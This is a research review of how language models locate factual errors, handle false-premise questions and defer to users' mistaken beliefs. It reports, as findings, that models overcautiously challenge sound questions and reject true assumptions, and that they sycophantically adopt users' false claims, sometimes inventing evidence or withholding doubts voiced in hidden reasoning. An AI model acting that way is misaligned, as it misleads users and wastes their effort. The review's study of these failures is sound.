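Researchers can avoid arguments about where an error starts and ends by asking models for a description or an excerpt instead of the exact false words. *Fine-Grained Detection of Context-Grounded Hallucinations Using LLMs* (Peisakhovsky, Gekhman and colleagues, 2025), whose dataset is called FINAL, had models write a sentence describing each error in a summary. *FLAWS* (Xi, Rao and colleagues, 2025) asked for up to ten suspicious excerpts from a research paper, most serious first. *An Empirical Analysis of Factual Errors in Human-Written Text* (Iwamoto, Omura and Ishihara, 2026), from the Japanese newspaper publisher Nikkei, did ask for the exact words, but gave the models no evidence to check the article against.

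| Test | The errors | What counts as a hit | Best result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | False details in news stories | Marked words overlap the annotators' | F1 0.43 (DeepSeek-V3.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5) |
| Peisakhovsky and colleagues | Details in summaries that the source text doesn't support | Description matches one in the answer key | F1 0.67 (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) |
| Xi and colleagues | A planted error that undermines a paper's key claim | Any of up to ten excerpts matches an affected passage | 39.1% of errors (GPT-5) |
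| Iwamoto and colleagues, planted errors | Swapped words and numbers in newspaper articles | The model marks the wrong word | F1 0.52 (GPT-5.4) |
| Iwamoto and colleagues, real errors | Mistakes that the newspaper later corrected | The model marks the wrong word | F1 0.17 (GPT-5.4) |

The results don't form a ranking of difficulty. Wrong flags lower an F1 score, for instance, but they cost a model nothing in *FLAWS*.

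FINAL reports the highest score, although the four models it tested all date from 2024. It contains 1,405 summaries with their source texts, and about four-fifths of the summaries have at least one error. GPT-4o compared each model's descriptions of the errors with the answer key, and its matches agreed closely with those of human annotators. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, reasoning step by step, found 67% of the errors, and 66% of the errors it reported were real.

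The score probably understates how well these models would find an ordinary false detail. FINAL counts anything the source doesn't support as an error, even if it is true. For example, one source text says that a Japanese spacecraft landed on an asteroid, and a summary that correctly names the asteroid as Ryugu contains an error because the source doesn't give the name. Additions like this were the most common kind of miss for all four models. When annotators replaced the true additions with false ones, such as a different British city for London, detection of these formerly missed errors rose to 88.1%. Models seem to treat facts they learned in training as supported by the source.

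People miss errors in summaries too. An earlier team had labelled 500 of the summaries error-free. When Peisakhovsky and colleagues reviewed these summaries with suggestions from a language model, they found errors in 128 of them.

### Errors chosen to be hard

*FLAWS* is difficult by design. Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 rewrote passages in machine-learning papers so that one of the paper's central claims no longer held. Xi and colleagues then had each model look for the errors it had inserted and discarded the ones it found, which left only 39% of Gemini's errors and 7% of GPT-5's. GPT-5's 39.1% success rate therefore applies to unusually well-hidden errors, and the model would presumably do better on typical ones.

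The number of guesses also matters a great deal, and some of GPT-5's lead comes from making more of them. GPT-5 usually listed about nine excerpts, while Gemini 2.5 Pro usually listed four. GPT-5's first excerpt contained the error only 9.0% of the time, and at least one of its first three did so 19.2% of the time. Grok 4 was about level with GPT-5 on first guesses, at 8.8%, but reached only 23.4% with ten guesses.

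A human reviewer who used GPT-5 this way would have to read about nine excerpts per paper, and in six out of ten papers the planted error wouldn't be among them. Some of the other excerpts may point to real flaws in the original papers, but the test doesn't measure this.

The errors in the Nikkei study are closer to the altered claims in this report. Iwamoto and colleagues sorted 234 corrections the newspaper printed between 2020 and 2023. Most concerned a single word or number, such as Washington State for Oregon or two tons for 20,000 tons. The researchers planted similar errors in other Nikkei articles. When the original word appeared more than once, they changed every instance so that a contradiction within the article wouldn't reveal the error.

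With six examples in its prompt, GPT-5.4 found only 39% of the false words, though about 79% of the words it marked were false. It did best when the surrounding text exposed the error and much worse when it needed outside knowledge. Even then, misplaced digits and wrong units were relatively easy to find, probably because they produce absurd values. If an article gives the record for the heaviest person as 635 grams, a reader doesn't need to know the record to see the mistake. This is consistent with *NumPert*, where the smallest changes to numbers were among the hardest to catch.

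GPT-5.4's F1 fell from 0.52 to 0.17 on 147 errors from the real corrections. The newspaper's writers and editors had missed these errors, so they were probably harder than average. Many also involve obscure facts. One correction changed a company's capital from 30 million yen to 35 million, and a model without search access has little chance of knowing which is right. The low score reflects the limits of checking from memory more than the model's ability to compare a claim with evidence.

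### Pointing at the right sentence in a correct note

Research on medical notes shows that a model can point to the right place without having understood the error.

MEDEC is a collection of 3,848 clinical texts, some of which contain one wrong sentence. *Medmarks* (2026) describes the task as detecting whether a text contains an error, finding the wrong sentence and correcting it. The errors concern diagnosis, treatment, medication, patient management or the organism causing a disease. According to *A Systematic Analysis of Large Language Models with RAG-enabled Dynamic Prompting* (2025), older models such as Claude 3.5 and GPT-4o reached about 70% accuracy in detecting whether there was an error and 66% in finding the sentence. The small gap suggests that models that judged a text correctly usually identified the right sentence too.

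In *Toward Better Assessment of LLMs' Performance in Clinical Error Detection*, Zhang and Beheshti (2026) tested models on 286 pairs of MEDEC notes. The notes in each pair differ in one sentence, which contains an error in only one of them. The models saw each note on its own and had to give a verdict and cite evidence. Tossing a coin for each note would get both notes right in 25% of pairs. The best of 15 open models, UltraMedical 70B, scored 24.3%, and GPT-5 mini scored 42.3%.

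*MedErrBench* (2026) points out that most research on errors in clinical notes relies on MEDEC, which covers one language and a limited range of errors. But the problem extends beyond MEDEC. Zhang and Beheshti also used three other test sets, in English, Chinese and Japanese, and 13 of the 15 open models averaged below 25% across all four.

A model can do worse than a coin toss because it tends to give both notes in a pair the same label. Gemma 3 4B, a small open model, flagged 94% of the notes with errors but marked only 7% of the correct ones as correct, and got both notes right in fewer than 5% of pairs. The three models with the highest F1 on the MEDEC notes, including Gemma 3 4B, had the lowest scores on pairs.

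Zhang and Beheshti examined the pairs in which a model had called both notes wrong. In the MEDEC note with the error, the evidence the model cited overlapped with the wrong sentence 69% of the time on average, compared with about 13% for a sentence picked at random. But in 38% of these pairs, the model also cited the corresponding sentence in the correct note. For example, it would object to a note that named the wrong bacterium and also to the same note with the right one.

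Zhang and Beheshti conclude that the models can locate the relevant text but can't judge it. The first part of that conclusion may overstate the models' ability, because the sentence that names the diagnosis or the bacterium is an obvious one to cite whether or not it is wrong. They acknowledge that prominent terms may account for part of the result. Pointing to the right words is good evidence that a model has found an error only if it doesn't also point to those words in the paired original.

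Most of the models were small, and the researchers didn't test the strongest commercial ones. GPT-5 mini did much better than the open models but still failed on more than half of the pairs.

### Telling the model to check

A model that reviews a document without looking for errors may miss some it could have found. Alharbi (2026), in *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?*, tested this by planting 145 errors in 55 machine-learning manuscripts. Most of the errors contradicted something elsewhere in the same manuscript. For example, the abstract might claim a 2.5-fold speed-up when the results still reported 2.25. A model could find such errors without outside knowledge, much as it could in a test that supplies the evidence.

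Two open models, Qwen2.5-VL-72B and Pixtral-Large, reviewed the manuscripts. A review counted as finding an error only if it identified both where the error was and what was wrong. The models found 12.1% of the errors when given an ordinary request for a review, and 22.2% when also told to check the abstract's numbers against the results and the text against the figures.

Detection rates varied widely by type of error. With the ordinary prompt and only the text of the manuscript, Pixtral-Large caught 36% of the contradictory numbers and Qwen caught 1%. Neither model caught any of the reversed trends, such as accuracy that "degrades" with depth when the tables show it improving. Both models are well behind current ones, so the size of the effect may be different in newer models.

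Alharbi used the checking instruction only on manuscripts with planted errors, so it isn't clear how many false alarms it would cause in clean ones. Other results suggest that false alarms could be a problem. When Peisakhovsky and colleagues correctly told models that the summaries they were checking contained errors, GPT-4o found 55% of the errors, up from 51%, but the share of its reports that were correct fell from 77% to 70%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's scores didn't change.

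Telling a model to be cautious about reporting errors can make it report too few. When Zhang and Beheshti told models to answer "no error" if the evidence was ambiguous, seven of the 15 open models went from flagging most notes to clearing most of them on at least one test set. The instruction mostly changed which mistakes the models made, and at least 13 of them still scored below 25% on pairs.

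Asking a model to list errors seems to work better than first asking whether there are any. Claude 3.5 Sonnet found 67% of the errors in summaries when it listed them directly, but 51% when it first had to decide whether a summary contained any. With the extra step, a larger share of the errors it reported were real (76%, up from 66%), but its F1 score fell from 0.67 to 0.61, and the other three models' F1 scores also fell. Peisakhovsky and colleagues suggest that having to list every error may encourage a more thorough reading. Someone checking a text may therefore get better results from "list anything that's wrong" than from "is this true?", as long as they are willing to check a few more false alarms.

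### Repairing an answer, with and without a hint

Models seem to do much better when they can rewrite a faulty text instead of pointing to the fault. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, started with answers that OpenAI's o3 model had given to 500 difficult questions, many of them about code or mathematics. Gemini 3 Flash made four faulty versions of each answer, 2,000 in total, each with one type of error: a swapped name or other entity, a reversed logical condition, a swapped cause and effect, or a missing crucial detail. Gemini 3 Flash and Qwen3 8B then had to improve the faulty answers without being told that there was an error.

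Gemini repaired the error in 86.3% of the answers, far above the localisation scores. But repair is an easier task because the model has the original question, so it can work out the answer again and replace the wrong detail without identifying it. A high repair rate therefore doesn't show that the model could have told the user what was wrong.

Swapped entities, such as one programming library for another, appear to be the hardest kind of error to repair, but the evidence is weak. On the 500 difficult questions and 250 creative-writing tasks combined, Gemini repaired 72% of the swapped entities and between 77% and 80% of each of the other kinds. On the difficult questions alone, it repaired about 85% of both swapped entities and omissions, only slightly less than the other two kinds. The creative-writing results are less reliable because human checkers found that about 41% of the planted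 changes they examined there hadn't made the answer wrong, as can happen when a character's name is changed in a short story.

The researchers also wrote hints in the style of a hurried user. Some only said that the answer was wrong, some named the problem, and some gave the correction. The table shows the share of errors that each model repaired. The researchers tested the two weaker kinds of hint on a smaller sample, so small differences may be due to chance.

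| Hint from the user | Gemini 3 Flash | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 86.3% | 49.2% |
| Says only that the answer is wrong | 89.7% | 59.5% |
| Names the problem | 92.8% | 65.9% |
| Gives the correction | 95.6% | 80.8% |

(In the paper's text, the figures for Qwen are slightly lower: 42.7% without a hint and 77.9% with the correction.)

Hints helped the weaker model most, perhaps because it had more errors left to fix. Even so, Qwen failed to repair about a fifth of the errors when the user had supplied the correction.

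How easily a model spots a wrong detail can also depend on the comparison. When Gemini 3.1 Pro compared o3's original answers with the faulty versions, it preferred the original at least 96% of the time for every kind of error. Don-Yehiya and colleagues then gave it 205 harder pairs of rewritten answers, in which only the version written with a hint had fixed the error. It chose the corrected version 54.6% of the time. Gemini 3 Flash had failed to fix these errors without help, so they were probably harder to notice. The rewritten answers also differed in style and layout, and the researchers found signs that Gemini 3.1 Pro was favouring polish over accuracy.

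Every answer in the hint experiment contained a planted error, so a user who said "wrong" was nearly always right. The experiment doesn't show how often the same one-word hint would cause a model to change a correct answer.

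## Questions that carry a false detail

A wrong detail often appears in a question from a user who wants an answer and hasn't asked for a fact-check. "What did Marie Curie do with the money from the chemistry prize in 1921?" takes the wrong year for granted. Linguists call this a presupposition, which is something a question assumes without asserting it. A good reply points out the error and then answers the question. A reply that only discusses the money treats the whole claim as true and leaves the user believing that the prize came in 1921.

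### The Moses illusion

Psychologists studied errors like this in people long before chatbots. When asked "How many animals of each kind did Moses take on the Ark?", most people answer "two", although in the Bible the ark was Noah's. People usually miss the error despite having the knowledge to catch it. *Memory and the Moses illusion* (Bottoms, Eslick and Marsh, 2010) describes people who overlook such errors and later show that they know the right name. Similarly, *Expertise effects in the Moses illusion* (Cantor and Marsh, 2017) reports that readers who know the Pacific is the largest ocean often don't notice when a text calls the Atlantic the largest.

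*Partial matching in the Moses illusion* (Kamas, Reder and Ayers, 1996) describes how earlier experiments ruled out three explanations for why people answer such questions without pointing out the error. People found it easier to answer the gist of a question than to spot errors, and the reverse would be expected if they were noticing errors and politely ignoring them. They spent at least as long reading the wrong word when they missed the error as when they caught it, so they weren't skipping over the word. Studying the facts beforehand made people faster and better at answering but no better at spotting errors, so the problem wasn't a failure to recall the relevant fact.

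The remaining explanation is partial matching, in which people compare the words of a question with what they remember and accept the question if the overlap is large enough. Moses sometimes goes unnoticed in place of Noah because both are biblical figures, but Nixon never would. The overlap may not need to be in meaning. In *The Moses, Mega-Moses, and Armstrong Illusions*, people usually accepted a question about what Louis Armstrong said when he first stepped onto the moon, although the jazz musician has little in common with Neil Armstrong besides a surname.

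Kamas and colleagues also tested whether people could get better at catching these errors. Students first studied the facts, with one word in capitals, and then answered questions, half of which contained an error. They were told to answer "can't say" to any faulty question. They missed 24% of the errors when the capitals had been on the word that would later be wrong ("NOAH"), and 33% when the capitals had been on the answer ("TWO"). But capitals on the critical word also made students object slightly more often to sound questions, and their ability to tell faulty questions from sound ones didn't differ significantly between the two conditions. The researchers concluded that drawing attention to the critical word made people more willing to object but no better at telling the two kinds of question apart. Attempts to make language models check their questions have the same problem.

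### From GPT-3 to Gemini 3

Cai, Duan and colleagues (2023), in *Do large language models resemble humans in language use?*, gave trivia questions containing wrong words to an early version of ChatGPT and to Vicuna, a small open model. One question was about which comic strip features Snoopy, who is a dog. Some versions called him a cat, a strong impostor because it is close in meaning to "dog", and others called him a mouse, a weaker one. The researchers told the models to answer "wrong" if they noticed an error, and gave an example.

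ChatGPT reported 13% of the strong impostors and 17% of the weak ones. Vicuna reported about 2% of each. Partial matching predicts that strong impostors will be harder to notice, as they are for people. The evidence for this in ChatGPT is limited, because the difference was no longer statistically significant when Cai and colleagues left out questions used as examples in published research, which may have been in its training data.

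Those results don't show whether the models had the right facts. Hagendorff, Fabi and Kosinski (2022) checked this in *Thinking Fast and Slow in Large Language Models* with 50 newly written questions, such as one that asked which artist designed the Sagrada Família "located in Madrid". If a model answered "Antoni Gaudí" without comment, the researchers reset it and asked where the church is. They counted the first answer as failing to catch the false detail only if the model then correctly answered Barcelona.

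GPT-3 was misled by 72% of the trick questions and caught the false detail in 18%. People were misled by 64% and caught it in 26%. ChatGPT caught it in 74% with GPT-3.5 and 88% with GPT-4. GPT-4 properly flagged the error in the question about the church by correcting the city, and it still named Gaudí.

Hagendorff and Fabi (2023), in *Human-Like Intuitive Behavior and Reasoning Biases Emerged in Language Models*, suggest that GPT-3 failed because people rarely respond to a question by challenging it, so its training text contained few such replies. In the experiment by Hagendorff and colleagues, a reminder to check for invalid assumptions raised GPT-3's success rate from 18% to 54%. They didn't try the reminder on sound questions, so some of the gain could come from GPT-3 objecting more readily to any question.

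Despite GPT-4's 88%, newer models still miss many less conspicuous errors. Wang, Shwartz and Gonen (2026), in *Don't 'Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About*, tested Gemini 3 Flash on four sets of questions. The table shows how the model did without search results or an instruction to look for errors.

| Questions | False assumption missed | Sound question wrongly challenged |
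|---|---|---|
| Search-engine queries | 15% | 2% |
| Facts with one name or other entity swapped | 24% | 8% |
| Requests for explanations on Reddit | 26% | 0% |
| Questions based on cancer myths | 69% | 0% |

The swapped facts, from a dataset called Syn-QA², are the closest to altered claims. Each faulty question has a sound partner that differs in one entity, although some of the swaps are absurd, such as a question about the year in which Anne Frank gave birth to Goethe. Web search reduced the misses on these questions from 24% to 11%, so many of them probably came from missing knowledge. It made almost no difference to the cancer questions. (Gemini 3 Flash also graded the answers. In a check on the other three datasets, its scores agreed well with those of human graders.)

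Small models can still do very badly. *Confidently Wrong, Silently So* (2026) audited a language model that runs on the user's device. The model made up an answer to 69% of 110 questions with false premises, compared with about 26% for a Gemma model of similar size and 13% for a Llama model. Some of the questions asked about things that don't exist, rather than real things with one detail wrong.

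### Stronger assumptions

A user can assume something tentatively or treat it as settled. Sathyanathan, Vasisht and Pruthi (2026), in *Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions*, measured how much this matters, using about 13,000 claims. Roughly 10,400 came from a game in which players wrote tricky claims based on Wikipedia, 1,945 were health claims and 693 were scientific claims. Each claim appeared in requests of five strengths. Applied to the wrong date for Curie's chemistry prize, they would look something like this:

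- Neutral: "Is it true that Curie won the chemistry prize in 1921?"
- Mild: "I've heard that Curie won the chemistry prize in 1921. What else do you know about it?"
- Unequivocal: "Everyone knows Curie won the chemistry prize in 1921. Can you give me more evidence?"
- Writing request: "Reliable sources say Curie won the chemistry prize in 1921. Could you help me write an article confirming it?"
- Writing demand: "Write a report, with sources, on how Curie won the chemistry prize in 1921."

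Another language model, GPT-OSS 20B, classified each reply as agreeing with the claim, disagreeing with it or neutral. A reply counted as accurate if it agreed with a true claim, disagreed with a false one or was neutral on a mixed one. The next table gives accuracy on true and false claims, averaged over the five strengths. "Off" means no reasoning before the answer, except for GPT-5 Mini, which used its minimal setting. GPT-5 Mini and GPT-OSS used medium reasoning in the "on" columns.

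| Model | True claims, reasoning off | True claims, on | False claims, off | False claims, on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 20B | 64% | 75% | 45% | 58% |
| Qwen3 8B | 77% | 70% | 55% | 67% |
| Qwen3 32B | 80% | 77% | 60% | 66% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 74% | 74% | 63% | 68% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 70% | 83% | 72% | 73% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 87% | 86% | 69% | 74% |

Reasoning raised overall accuracy by 2 to 11 percentage points, but the reasoning models still failed to challenge 26% to 42% of the false presuppositions. Some of the improvement seems to come from models disagreeing more often whether or not a claim is true, since Qwen3 8B's accuracy rose 12 points on false claims but fell 7 points on true ones.

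The wording of the request had a larger effect. With reasoning on, Gemini 2.5 Pro disagreed with 84% of the false claims when the question was neutral, but with only 59% when the user demanded a report. GPT-OSS 20B fell from 79% to 30%, and GPT-5 Mini from 79% to 63%. Since the claims were the same, missing knowledge can't explain these drops. Accuracy on true claims mostly rose as the requests became more forceful, as it would if the models were agreeing more.

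The five strengths differ in more than how firmly the user believes the claim. In the writing request, the user credits the claim to a reliable source, and in the last two, the user asks for an article instead of an answer. Experiments that change only who holds the belief separate these influences better. Someone who asks for an essay supporting a claim may also want it to be one-sided, but a report that presents 1921 as fact would still mislead its readers.

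With reasoning on, the models disagreed with 59% to 76% of the false Wikipedia claims but only 33% to 54% of the false scientific ones. The scientific claims are presumably more obscure, and a model that hasn't learned the correct detail is less able to dispute the user's assumption.

Sathyanathan and colleagues read 240 replies in which GPT-OSS 20B or Qwen3 32B had supported a false claim, and the reasoning behind them. In 57% of the cases, the reasoning expressed doubt at some point. In 43%, the model picked out supporting information, left out contrary evidence or misrepresented facts. It invented evidence in about 12%, almost always when asked for an article or report. In at least some cases, the model produced reasons for doubt before answering that the user never saw.

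### Claims that are partly true

The same experiment included mixed claims, all about health. Judging by the published percentages, there were about 160. The expected reply was neutral, but the models seldom gave one.

| Model | Neutral on mixed claims, reasoning off | Reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 20B | 25.7% | 7.9% |
| Qwen3 8B | 6.7% | 8.7% |
| Qwen3 32B | 5.1% | 7.1% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 22.1% | 17.5% |
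| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 18.5% | 5.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.4% | 3.9% |

The rates range from about 4% to 26%. Reasoning lowered them for four of the six models, with large drops for GPT-OSS and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Sathyanathan and colleagues attribute this to decisiveness, since the reasoning models also gave fewer neutral replies to true and false claims. Decisiveness helps when a claim is simply true or false but hurts when the claim is partly right.

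The conclusion that models almost never handle a half-true claim properly depends on how the judge would label a reply that flags the wrong detail, such as "The chemistry prize was in 1911; the rest is right". The judge's instructions define a neutral reply as one that takes no side or "both agrees and disagrees" with the claim. By that definition, such a reply is neutral and would count as accurate.

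But the instructions also tell the judge to choose "disagree" if the reply disputes the claim or is sceptical about it, which a flag also does. The worked examples make that label more likely. In one, the claim puts the death rate from flu at about 2%, the reply gives 0.1%, and the correct label is "disagree". The example of a neutral reply describes ongoing research into a cancer vaccine and takes no position on its prospects. None of the examples shows a reply that accepts one part of a claim and corrects another. The judge could easily have labelled many good flags as disagreement.

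The measure can also give too much credit, because a vague hedge counts as neutral and scores the same as a precise correction. GPT-5 Mini's results suggest that this happened. On its minimal setting, its neutral rate on mixed claims was between 14% and 18% for four of the five strengths, but 48% when the user asked for help with an article. On those requests, it also agreed with fewer true claims and disagreed with fewer false ones than at the next lower strength. It was probably avoiding a position on all the claims, perhaps by offering to help before writing anything, and some of those replies happened to match the expected label.

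Three people labelled 400 replies to check the judge. It agreed with them well overall (an F1 of 0.93), but less well on neutral replies (0.80). All 400 replies concerned true or false claims, so the check doesn't show how accurate the judge is on mixed ones.

The 4% to 26% is therefore the share of replies that the judge considered neutral, and the share that flagged the wrong part could be higher or lower. The results also don't show how many of the other replies agreed with the claim and how many disagreed. Agreeing would usually mean accepting the whole claim, but disagreeing could mean either rejecting all of it or usefully correcting it. The claims also weren't altered to contain one known error. A health claim can be mixed because it exaggerates a real finding, and then there may be no single word to correct. The finding that reasoning makes models more decisive is better supported,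 since it also appears in the replies to true and false claims.

### Facts that the model has but doesn't use

GPT-3 could correctly answer that the Sagrada Família is in Barcelona and still fail to correct a question that placed it in Madrid. Wang and colleagues' results suggest a similar gap in Gemini 3 Flash. They extracted the false assumptions from the questions and asked the model to judge each one as true or false. Without outside evidence, it rejected 93% of the false assumptions from the cancer questions. When it answered those questions, however, it failed to correct 69% of them.

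Gemini also rejected 67% of the true assumptions from sound cancer questions, so its rejections are weak evidence that it had recognized the false assumptions and failed to mention them. The result was clearer for the swapped facts. Gemini rejected 92% of the false assumptions and 26% of the true ones, which means it could usually tell them apart. Even there, part of the improvement over ordinary answering came from Gemini objecting more often in general.

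Wagner (2026), in *Two Axes of LLM Abstention*, looked for the missing knowledge in the models' hidden states, the lists of numbers a model computes as it processes a question and uses to produce its answer. Wagner trained simple classifiers to predict from these numbers whether a question rests on a false presupposition. The test used 1,000 real questions from a Reddit forum, half of them with false presuppositions, and five small open models with between 2 and 14 billion parameters.

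Each score in the next table is the chance that a signal ranks a randomly chosen faulty question as more suspect than a randomly chosen sound one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect signal scores 1.

| Signal | Score across the five models |
|---|---|
| The model's confidence in its answer, measured from its word probabilities | 0.49–0.58 |
| Asking the model whether it can answer correctly | 0.54–0.66 |
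| Asking the model whether its answer was true | 0.54–0.58 |
| Asking the model whether the question's premise is sound | 0.43–0.67 |
| A classifier that sees only the words of the question | 0.59 |
| A classifier trained on the hidden state | 0.69–0.73 |
| The difference between the average hidden states for faulty and sound questions | 0.74–0.78 |

The models answered faulty questions about as confidently as sound ones. Asking them directly to judge the premises helped a little in distinguishing the two. Qwen2.5 7B, for instance, gave high average scores to both, 0.93 for sound questions and 0.84 for faulty ones. Every signal from the hidden state distinguished them better than asking did.

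A score of about 0.7 falls short of showing that a model encodes the particular fact misstated in the question. The classifiers learned from labelled examples, whereas the models answered Wagner's questions without any, so the comparison somewhat favours the hidden state. A classifier that Wagner trained on a different dataset, in which many of the unanswerable questions are philosophical and contain no factual error, still scored 0.65 to 0.70 on the Reddit questions. The signal may therefore partly reflect that a question is odd or hard to answer, and it could be present even if the model had not identified the wrong word.

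(On that other dataset, the hidden-state classifiers scored 0.97 to 0.99. But a classifier that saw only the words of the questions scored 0.87, so most of the apparent success came from differences in vocabulary.)

The hidden signal did have a practical use. Wagner gave Llama 3.1 8B 120 faulty and 120 sound questions from the Reddit set. With an ordinary prompt, the model explicitly challenged none of the false premises. When also told to point out any false assumption, it challenged 74% of the faulty questions, but also 57% of the sound ones. It once denied that Neosporin, an antibiotic ointment, is an antibiotic. Qwen2.5 7B challenged 76% of the faulty questions and 78% of the sound ones, so its objections did not help identify the faulty questions.

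Wagner then used the hidden-state classifier to decide which questions should get the extra instruction. Llama now challenged 42% of the faulty questions and 14% of the sound ones. Wagner describes this as roughly tripling the precision of the challenges, but with equal numbers of faulty and sound questions, the share of challenges that were justified rose from about 56% to 75%. That is still an improvement, though Llama missed more false premises. Users can't use this method themselves because it requires access to the model's internals.

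A model can be right to challenge a question but give the wrong correction. Wagner used an automatic check to compare the models' challenges with the dataset's own corrections, and found that Llama correctly challenged 47% of the faulty questions and Qwen 61%. The check missed some corrections that were right but worded differently, so the true figures may be higher.

### The cost of challenging sound questions

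Most questions don't contain a false assumption. Wang and colleagues read 100 questions from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, and found false assumptions in about 13. With a sample that small, the true share could plausibly be from about 8% to 21%. It is probably higher in fields such as medicine, where many people asking questions know little about the subject.

If 13% of questions contain a false assumption, telling a model like Llama 3.1 8B to look for false assumptions does little good. If the model then challenges 74% of faulty questions and 57% of sound ones, only about one challenge in six is justified. When the hidden-state classifier chooses when to apply the instruction, still only about three in ten challenges are justified.

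Wang and colleagues compared several ways of making models catch false assumptions. They scored replies to faulty questions from 1 (misses or reinforces the false assumption) to 5 (identifies it and explains the error). They scored replies to sound questions from 1 (wrongly claims that there is a false assumption) to 5 (treats the question as normal). If $V_F$ and $V_T$ are the average scores on faulty and sound questions, the expected score in ordinary use is

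$$0.13\,V_F + 0.87\,V_T.$$

The table applies this to Gemini 3 Flash on the cancer questions, without outside evidence. The averages follow from the percentages Wang and colleagues published for each score.

| Method | Faulty questions | Sound questions | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer directly | 2.2 | 5.0 | 4.6 |
| Decide first whether the question has a false assumption | 4.7 | 1.2 | 1.7 |
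| List the assumptions and check each one | 3.3 | 3.9 | 3.8 |
| Use a prompt tuned on faulty questions only | 4.9 | 2.6 | 2.9 |
| Use a prompt tuned on faulty and sound questions | 3.0 | 4.9 | 4.6 |

When Gemini first decided whether a question contained a false assumption, it caught almost all of the false assumptions but also challenged almost every sound question. The method is erratic. With web search available, Gemini challenged only 1% of the sound questions but missed 70% of the false assumptions. Wang and colleagues found that across their models and datasets, methods that did better on faulty questions tended to do worse on sound ones, and that answering directly gave the best expected score.

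The prompt tuned on both kinds of question is a partial exception. On the cancer questions, it matched direct answering overall and raised the share of false assumptions that Gemini fully corrected from 29% to 50%. On the Reddit questions, however, it did worse than direct answering because it led to too many unnecessary challenges. A developer could reasonably try this kind of tuning, as long as they also test it on plenty of sound questions.

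The expected score also assumes that losing a point on a faulty question is no worse than losing one on a sound question. Yet someone who acts on a myth about cancer treatment could come to serious harm, while an unnecessary correction may only be annoying. Still, a point on a faulty question would have to matter about seven times as much as a point on a sound one for listing and checking assumptions to beat direct answering in the table. Even then, both tuned prompts would score higher. The scores for sound questions measure only whether the model raised a needless objection, not whether its answer was right.

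Wang and colleagues attribute most of the errors to the step where a model checks an assumption. Even when the researchers supplied the assumptions, so that models didn't have to find them, the models rejected many true ones. On the cancer questions, no model accepted more than 42% of the true assumptions. On the swapped facts, the small models accepted at most 46%, while Gemini 3 Flash accepted 74%, or 76% with web search. When Gemini could consult Wikipedia passages, reasoning made it reject more of the true assumptions. With the four most relevant passages, it accepted 68% without reasoning and 53% with it.

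The checkers had to reply "true" or "false", as in *NumPert*, with no option for assumptions they couldn't confirm. Wang and colleagues conclude that models often rejected what they couldn't verify. Some of these false alarms might be avoided if the model could answer "can't tell" and challenged the user only when it found a contradiction.

Training on lopsided examples can make a model worse at accepting sound questions. Wang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 7B on faulty questions about cancer, mixed with sound questions on other subjects. Before training, the model almost never corrected a false assumption about cancer and never challenged a sound cancer question. Afterwards, it fully corrected 62% of the false assumptions but also challenged every sound cancer question. It may have learned to object to the topic, since every cancer question in its training was faulty. When the researchers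 trained the same model on both faulty and sound questions from Reddit, it still accepted most of the sound ones but became no better at catching the faulty ones.

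## When the user asserts the claim

A user can also state the wrong detail as a belief, as in "I think Curie won the chemistry prize in 1921. Am I right?" Researchers ask the same question with and without the user's belief and count the answers that change, to tell whether the model is deferring to the user or doesn't know the date.

### Counting the changes

The counts in this table are invented. They describe 1,000 questions on which the user always backs the wrong answer.

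| Answer without the user's belief | Correct with it | Uncertain with it | Incorrect with it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 630 | 42 | 28 | 700 |
| Uncertain | 10 | 50 | 40 | 100 |
| Incorrect | 15 | 5 | 180 | 200 |

Each transition rate is a share of its row total. The correct-to-incorrect rate is 4% (28 out of 700), the correct-to-uncertain rate is 6%, and the uncertain-to-incorrect rate is 40%.

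The invented model agrees with the user's false belief 248 times, but in 180 of those cases it was wrong before the user said anything. Its accuracy falls from 70% to 65.5%, which understates the change, because 70 answers go from right to wrong and 25 go from wrong to right. The user gives the model no reason to correct those 25 answers, so the corrections are probably chance variation between runs, and some of the 70 new errors could be too.

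*Evaluating Sycophancy in Chinese Large Language Models on Factual Questions* applies this method to 12,165 yes/no questions drawn from Chinese search queries. Qwen-Plus, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Doubao-Seed-2.0-Lite, each run with reasoning on and off, could answer "yes", "no" or "uncertain". A false user belief lowered accuracy in five of the six setups, by at most 5.2 points.

With reasoning off, DeepSeek changed 12.1% of its correct answers to incorrect ones and 18.4% to "uncertain", a loss of about three in ten. Its overall accuracy fell by no more than 5.2 points, so many other answers must have become correct even though the user was arguing for the wrong answer. Some of the changes are therefore probably due to instability rather than deference to the user.

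Reasoning made all three models less likely to switch from a correct answer to "uncertain", but more likely to switch from "uncertain" to the user's wrong answer. With reasoning on, Qwen made the second switch 56.1% of the time. Telling the models to judge independently of the user raised Qwen's accuracy by up to 7.2 points but didn't help the other two, and it sometimes turned correct answers into uncertain ones. If a user wrongly believes the date is 1921, a model that switches to "uncertain" at least avoids confirming the error, but it also fails to correct it.

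Researchers also need to test models with users who are right, because a model that contradicted everyone would never adopt a user's false belief. Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025) give an arithmetic example in *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*. When the user believes that 18 − 12 = 6, they call it genuine agreement if the model says 6 and incorrect disagreement, the equivalent of a false alarm, if it says 5.

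### Deferring to the user or to any source

A changed answer shows that the added sentence had an effect, but not that the model was trying to please anyone. In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, published in October 2026, Shapira, Cheng and Orgad kept the wrong answer the same and varied who endorsed it. They tested two OpenAI models (GPT-5.6 Terra and Luna) and two Anthropic models (Claude Opus 5 and Sonnet 5) on multiple-choice questions that the models had answered correctly. For each question, they used the wrong answer that another model had found most plausible.

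Experts, textbooks and lookup tools influenced the models much more than the user did. The user influenced them more than an unnamed acquaintance did, so the models deferred somewhat to the user in particular. Models also followed a source more often when the prompt gave it a better track record. When the user and a more trustworthy source backed different wrong answers, models that changed their answer usually sided with the source.

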